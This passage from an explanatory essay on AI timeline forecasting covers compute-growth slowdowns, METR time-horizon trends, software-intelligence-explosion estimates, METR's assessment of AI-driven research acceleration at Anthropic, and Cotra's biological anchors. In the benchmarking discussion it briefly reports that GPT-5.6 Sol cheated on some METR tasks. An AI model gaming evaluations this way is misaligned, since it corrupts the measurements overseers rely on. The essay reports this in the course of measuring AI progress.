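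Returns could also increase. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, argues that people use much the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of a few years. An AI with those skills might then progress quickly from the shorter projects to the longer ones. In that case, the main forecast overstates the delay. Greenblatt doubts that this would make a large difference before AI can do one-month tasks with 80% reliability.

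### When compute growth halves

OpenAI's $600 billion spending plan is a realistic example of slower compute growth, because it implied that the company's compute would double each year instead of quadrupling. If compute is the only input to research, this slowdown would lengthen the doubling time for time horizons from seven months to 14.

Researchers matter too, and a company can keep hiring when compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced *E* in the second equation with a mixture of compute and staff, giving staff a weight of 0.67. The formula becomes

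growth of *Y* = γ × [(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × growth of compute + 0.95 × 0.67 × growth of staff]

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if hiring continues at that rate, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring makes little difference because training compute affects the horizon directly, and staff can't replace it. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold, the sum in square brackets falls from 2.12 to 1.21, or by 43%.

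| Yearly growth in research compute | Horizon doubling time, compute only | Horizon doubling time, staff growing 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 12 months |
| 1.4-fold | 29 months | 20 months |

If budgets are flat, the last figure in the table is too optimistic, because companies would probably stop hiring too. With no growth in staff and 1.4-fold growth in compute, the doubling time would be about 34 months.

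These calculations assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, which did not happen with GPT-5. The original formula gives the two almost equal weight, although the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. If training compute doubled in a year while experiment compute quadrupled, total research compute would grow 3.8-fold, but time horizons would grow about a quarter more slowly than if both had quadrupled. A forecaster with separate projections for the two should therefore enter them separately.

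A shortage of data also affects only the training term. The central deduction of 0.05 orders of magnitude a year would slow the growth of time horizons by about 4% when compute quadruples and 9% when it doubles.

### The lag between compute and progress

Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress slows as soon as compute growth does. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* instead expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, including how to prepare the data and avoid failed runs, so they would still be getting better at using the last big expansion after it ended. Researchers would also have good experiments left to run on their existing compute for a while.

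The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. One reason was that companies would use their existing staff and chips more carefully once they were no longer expanding so fast.

The second equation already contains part of this lag. If λ is one, algorithmic progress gets about halfway to its new rate in the time experiment compute takes to double. Doubling takes six months when compute grows fourfold a year and twelve months when it grows twofold. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because it is short at present rates, and they expect it to lengthen only slightly in a slowdown. But if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, it takes about two years to double, so the transition after a severe slowdown is too long to ignore.

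Even so, the equation gives a shorter lag than the commenter's guess. If λ is one and compute had been growing fourfold a year, algorithmic progress would halve about nine months after compute stopped growing. A delay of two to three years would require a λ of about 0.24 to 0.36, or some other source of delay, such as the time it takes to master larger systems. Nobody has observed a long compute slowdown at a frontier developer, so the lag is uncertain, and one to three years is a reasonable range.

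A simple way to include it is to let the old pace continue for *L* years after compute slows:

delay = (*s* − 1) × (*T* − *L*)

Slower compute growth does not delay a milestone that would arrive within the lag after the slowdown begins. In August 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and forecast that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, near the time when compute growth would start to slow. With a two-year lag, a slowdown beginning in 2028 would not delay that milestone.

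The lag starts when growth in research compute slows, which happens after spending slows. A forecaster who has already projected the stock of compute has accounted for that delay and should not add it again.

### Comparing the projection with 2026

The 2025 projection put the slowdown in compute growth around 2028, so compute data from 2026 do not yet test it. OpenAI's compute spending tripled in 2026. If the company follows its $600 billion plan with steady growth, the slowdown would begin in 2027, a year earlier than projected.

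Time horizons have recently grown faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new tasks changed its estimate of the recent trend but not of the long-run doubling time, which METR rounds to seven months.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
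|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure for the revised tasks uses METR's old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since then, the choice of tasks accounts for a good part of the difference. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

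The trend is less sensitive to errors in how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every seven months, such an error shifts the date of a milestone by eight months, or by 17 months once compute growth has halved.

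Faster growth in time horizons without a matching increase in compute growth is a problem for the formula, because its derivation assumes that both grow at constant rates. If compute still quadruples each year and horizons double every 131 days, each tenfold increase in research compute now comes with a 25-fold increase in the horizon instead of about an eightfold one, so something other than the amount of compute must have changed.

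Reinforcement learning is one possible reason for the recent speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began improving faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, although mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it took only a small part of their compute. The essay *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of that compute.

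AI's own contribution to research can also affect the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labour, much of it from AI, produced the speed-up without running into a shortage of compute. That conclusion counts against the compute-only version of the formula, which also assumes there is no software feedback loop.

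It is hard to tell whether growth in time horizons slowed later in 2026, because the best models have reached the limit of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. The seven-month trend from GPT-5 predicts about 6.5 hours for that date, which is inside the interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's results for it as 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as success. METR does not consider any of the three robust. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as both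 improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Data from real work avoid this ceiling but give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The implied doubling time is about five months, which falls between the doubling times of METR's trend since 2023 and its long-run trend.

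The same curves put the 80% horizon at only about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Two points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far, but Naam also finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But on its own tasks, METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. If the 50% and 80% trends diverge in real work, milestones that require high reliability will come later than the Whitfill forecast implies, even without a compute slowdown.

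### Applying the formula to current projections

The spending and supply projections suggest that a leading developer's research compute will grow fourfold a year through 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.4-fold a year from 2030. The next table uses these growth rates to estimate when AI could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). It starts from a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, which is the longest METR considers measurable and is close to what a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives for that date.

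| Compute and lag | Doubling every 7 months before the slowdown | Doubling every 131 days before the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps quadrupling | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| Compute slows from 2029, no lag | Late 2036 | Mid-2030 |
| Compute slows from 2029, two-year lag | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 |

With a seven-month doubling time and no lag, the slowdown delays the milestone by almost six years. The delay is only one year with the faster trend, because AI gets most of the way to the milestone before compute growth slows. A two-year lag removes nearly all of the delay in both cases.

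The compute slowdown would still delay more distant milestones. The seven-month trend puts the milestone for tasks ten times longer around the end of 2032. The slowdown would postpone that date by about twelve years without a lag and by almost six years with one.

The seven-month column is safer for dates after 2028, because a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning may explain much of the recent acceleration. For the next year or two, the 131-day trend is closer to what METR has measured. Using it beyond then assumes that whatever has sped up progress since 2023 will continue after compute growth slows. The most plausible reason to expect this is AI's growing role in research.

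## Allowing for AI that does AI research

The slowdown formula leaves out research labour because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments alone determine how fast methods improve. If AI systems can do researchers' work, a developer can add labour without hiring anyone, and progress might stay fast after compute growth slows.

In the software feedback loop, a better method lets a developer run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, on the same chips. These researchers find further improvements, which supply still more research labour. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, progress accelerates without new hardware, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. If it doesn't, AI researchers still speed up progress, but the effect fades.

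### The condition for acceleration

With labour included, the equation for algorithmic progress becomes

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × (*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α)^λ

*A* is the efficiency gain from better methods, *E* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. Labour's share, α, is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute is fixed. If *A* doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* and dividing both sides by *A* gives

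growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(αλ − β)

The growth rate rises over time only if αλ is larger than β, which is the same as

α × (λ ÷ β) > 1

The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research effort, or how many times efficiency eventually doubles when labour and compute both double.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If methods improved at a steady rate over those years, the return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort:

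λ ÷ β = growth of *A* ÷ [(1 − α) × growth of compute + α × growth of staff]

Their logarithmic growth rates were 1.1 for efficiency (threefold a year), 1.3 for compute spending (3.7-fold) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its share of the contribution to output. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute takes 59–75% of research money and used 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for labour. The return is then

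1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

and the test for acceleration gives 0.33 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31, less than a third of what an explosion requires.

Whitfill and colleagues later cited the same work but reversed its shares, giving 0.67 to labour and 0.33 to compute. The swap makes little difference to their forecast. With the original shares, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by 47% instead of 43%. The swap also doesn't change the result of the test, because 0.67 × 0.95 is 0.64, which is still below one.

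Both inputs to research eventually depend on compute if the AI researchers themselves run on the developer's chips. In that case *L* grows in proportion to compute × *A*, and in the long run

growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) ÷ [1 − α × (λ ÷ β)] × growth of compute

With Ho and Whitfill's figures, the multiplier is 1.38, compared with 0.95 in the compute-only formula, and effective compute grows 22% faster than that formula predicts. But below the threshold, halving compute growth still halves progress, even with full automation.

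Automating AI research does provide a one-time gain. If AI multiplies research labour by 1,000, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 1,000^0.31, or about nine, not counting the extra AI researchers this gain makes possible. With a fixed human staff and compute growing 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would take about four years to grow ninefold.

Several omissions could make the estimate too low. OpenAI borrows ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so total research effort grew less than the company's own and the true return is higher. However, the return would have to be about three for the test to reach one. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, which would hide any acceleration from reasoning models.

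A bigger omission is that better methods make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If *L* grows as *A*^*c* instead of in proportion to *A*, the condition becomes α × *c* × (λ ÷ β) > 1, so *c* must exceed about 3.2. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to multiply useful research labour roughly ninefold. Nobody has good data on whether that is realistic.

Other omissions could make the estimate too high. Some discoveries have to come in sequence, and experiments take time no matter how many researchers there are. If most of the gain in efficiency came from better training data, AI researchers might also improve efficiency less than the equation implies.

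Ho and Whitfill made a second set of estimates of the returns to research effort, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates were above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. Those returns support an explosion only if AI labour can replace all research inputs, including compute. When multiplied by a labour share of one third, the central estimates all fall below one. Ho and Whitfill concluded that existing data can't settle the question and proposed experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

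### Compute as a bottleneck

The equation above has no upper limit on research speed, since enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists often use a more general formula in which labour and compute can be poor substitutes. With equal weights it is

research speed = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

Compute, labour and speed all equal one today, and ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the earlier mixture with equal shares. When ρ is negative and compute stays at one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so speed cannot exceed 2^(−1 ÷ ρ).

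| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute could stop an explosion early. It had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, about −0.4. At that value, research can reach at most six times its present speed. Estimates for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

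Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He pointed out that the economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best employee would speed up AI progress sixfold.

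Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses gradually find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. A maximum below ten times today's speed also seems too low to Davidson, because researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. A maximum of at least ten times would put ρ above −0.3, and Davidson's most likely range is −0.2 to zero.

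The most important reply for a compute slowdown is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When training methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better methods don't increase their number. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

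This is a strong argument that not every experiment needs to be large, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough. Researchers limited to small runs would underestimate inventions that, like the Transformer, matter much more at scale.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that labour and compute are balanced today. A laboratory with the same chips but only one slow researcher could use the formula to calculate the same maximum of 32 times its current speed, yet real laboratories probably already work more than 32 times faster than that one would. The table therefore illustrates how severe different bottlenecks would be, but it does not measure where the limit lies.

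Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. An earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, but it set ρ at zero, which Davidson now considers slightly too high. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years of progress is less than five orders of magnitude. It is about 3.2 orders of magnitude if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold.

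### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, this debate relied mostly on theory and rough historical averages. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at a leading developer. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

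METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

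The result depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added newer models to the data.

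The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both problems are reasons to put more weight on the lower half of METR's range, though neither means that AI progress has stayed at its old pace.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, though not faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

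Code output gives another rough indication. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that each researcher's total output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with the calculation.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's original report of about 100 pages, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The 80% is therefore the judgement of well-informed people rather than a reproducible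 measurement.

METR also looked for limits that might stop progress in the next twelve months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. However, its view changed several times during the study, and it is not confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

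### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate the increase required. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so the whole acceleration had to come from better methods. If methods had accounted for half of progress, they must now be improving three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they had accounted for two thirds.

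Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress and compute stays fixed, the labour required grows with the square of the speed-up. Cotra assumes progress becomes two to three times faster, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining it for several months takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much in all.

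This agrees with the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff polls, but the agreement is weak support because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's answer depends on labour's share. With Ho and Whitfill's share of about one third, labour has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

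Davidson considers METR's study strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI is already closer to automating research than he had expected and is improving faster. He considers it moderate evidence for an explosion, because each gain in AI capability seems to have produced more research labour than expected, but it provides little evidence about compute bottlenecks.

The table of research speeds shows why. If AI labour made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, ρ can't be as low as −1, because at that value even unlimited labour would only double research speed. But with ten times the labour, research is 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is zero. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish these values, although the speed-up has a ceiling of 32 times at −0.2 and no ceiling at zero. Limited compute could therefore barely affect today's speed-up and still prevent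 an explosion later.

The AI Futures Project made a larger change to its forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives the same figure. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model, which simulates AI automating its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now consider 2027 likely, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

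| Method | Forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
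| Exponential extrapolation of the labour gain that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly closely, but they share much of their evidence. They all rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so one error could shift several dates together. The key input, how much AI speeds up research, is also uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.24. If progress is three times the old rate, the same share gives a factor of 2.6.

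Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is slightly more demanding than human-level AI as defined here, so this forecast is the more relevant of their two.

Other close observers were also surprised by METR's result. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi had already expected fast acceleration and made little change to that view. thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Davidson remains less confident than the AI Futures Project, mainly because compute may still become a bottleneck.

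### Evidence from real research tasks

In OpenAI's data, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours has doubled since March, but it varies widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. If a project needs every kind of work, people still have to do the parts that agents can't, and those parts take up a growing share of the total time.

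Researchers also changed what they delegated as the models improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Easier or better-specified tasks would raise success rates even if the models hadn't improved, while harder tasks would make the rates understate the improvement.

People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining team said it developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These cases are few, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would need to make the same move from carrying out ideas to helping find them.

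An OpenAI survey gives a rough way to estimate how much labour the agents replace. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents let each person get 1.67 times as much done. The median answer to a separate question about compute was 30%, which implies a gain of 1.4 times with equal shares and about 2.1 times with Ho and Whitfill's. All three figures are far below Cotra's tenfold estimate for Anthropic.

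Answers to a hypothetical question may not match what teams would accept in practice, and the two companies may use AI differently. Still, OpenAI's measure of progress also shows a much smaller acceleration. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, although the two versions of the index may not be fully comparable.

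The amount of work agents do is growing faster than these measures of their value. The median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. Useful research doesn't grow in proportion to the hours agents work, particularly if people have to check the results.

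Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, which may happen as agents take over the other work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which OpenAI attributes to more available compute as well as wider use of Codex. The substitution formula predicts such an increase if ρ is negative, but it would also happen if compute and labour were each simply useful.

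Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. On real tasks inside AI companies, agents succeed 80% of the time only on jobs that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

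If horizons on real work doubled every seven months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about three years, or longer at the slower recent growth that Naam found. That is evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which would have to handle long projects reliably without human correction. It is weaker evidence against the present speed-up, because an agent that fails often can still save time when a researcher supervises it.

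Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the improvement. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but hiring and experiment compute remain possible causes. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't separate their effects from AI's.

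### Effects on forecasts that assume a compute slowdown

AI that does AI research can make a compute slowdown matter less by bringing a milestone forward to before compute slows, or by keeping methods improving quickly afterwards. The next table shows both effects for AI that completes tasks of one working year with 50% reliability. It uses the same starting horizon and compute growth rates as the earlier table for this milestone, with no lag and a seven-month doubling time before any AI speed-up.

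| Speed-up from AI research | Compute keeps quadrupling | Compute slows from 2029 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2031 | Late 2036 | Almost 6 years |
| 1.7-fold until the end of 2028, then none | Late summer 2029 | Early 2031 | 1.5 years |
| 1.7-fold throughout | Spring 2029 | Early 2030 | 8 months |

Even a temporary speed-up removes most of the delay. A forecaster who uses METR's faster trend, which has a doubling time of 131 days, should not automatically speed it up 1.7-fold as well. Speeding up the seven-month trend by that factor already gives nearly the same doubling time, about 125 days.

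On Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the speed-up would probably not last. To keep overall progress at 1.7 times its old rate in the long run, research labour would have to grow about 500-fold a year. At that pace of progress, growth in compute and efficiency would let a developer using a fixed share of its chips run only about 60 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. The rest would have to come from smarter researchers, a larger share of the chips or a higher return to research than Ho and Whitfill found. For a forecaster who accepts their estimates, the second row of the table is therefore a better central case than the third.

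If the acceleration condition holds, the delay could be close to zero, because AI would keep speeding up its own research on existing chips. The slowdown in compute growth would make no difference only if this acceleration began first. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would arrive one or two years before the earliest likely date for a severe slowdown. If it arrived in the 2030s, developers would already have had several years of slower growth in training runs and experiments.

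Faster research can also postpone the slowdown. More capable AI would probably earn more revenue, which would give investors a reason to pay for the training systems that Nesov thought unaffordable. Because this effect comes from higher spending, a forecaster should raise compute growth in the spending projection instead of adding another speed-up to algorithmic progress.

A date based on a compute slowdown therefore applies only if AI doesn't automate most AI research first. Before METR's study, it was reasonable to treat early automation as unlikely. Now both cases need substantial probability, so the slower dates should carry less weight than they did. They should still carry considerable weight, since most of the evidence for early automation comes from one company and the public can't see much of it. Uncertainty about compute bottlenecks also makes it harder to predict the effect of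 proposed caps on research compute, which would slow progress much less if AI labour could replace experiments.

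## Setting how much compute human-level AI needs

To turn a projection of compute growth into a date, forecasters must estimate how much effective compute human-level AI requires. They infer this from the computing power of the brain, the share of work that AI already does, the revenue it generates or its progress on tests. Each method also requires forecasters to assume how long spending can keep growing.

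### Cotra's biological anchors

The oldest forecasts compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much compute it would take to train such a system.

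Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone is more demanding than human-level AI because it also requires an effect on the economy.

The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, but there are several ways to count that computation, which Cotra called biological anchors. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives the median requirement under each anchor, assuming 2020 methods, and the weight Cotra gave each anchor.

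| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
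| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × examples needed × horizon length

A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The number of examples depends on the number of parameters. The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. Each thousandfold increase in it raises the median compute requirement about 300-fold.

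Cotra gave little weight to the lifetime anchor because it implied that the largest systems of the time had a good chance of already being transformative. The evolution anchor assumes that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that each did about as much computation as a nematode worm. Critics thought this calculation too strange to be informative, but it has little effect on the median. The three anchors that require the least compute have 30% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast.

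Cotra then projected when a developer could afford the required compute. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With American GDP growing 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, spending would reach that ceiling around 2042. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. These assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year before the ceiling and 1.8-fold after it.

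Cotra estimated a probability of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's probability by 2036 as 18% under best-guess assumptions, 2% under conservative ones and 45% under aggressive ones.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

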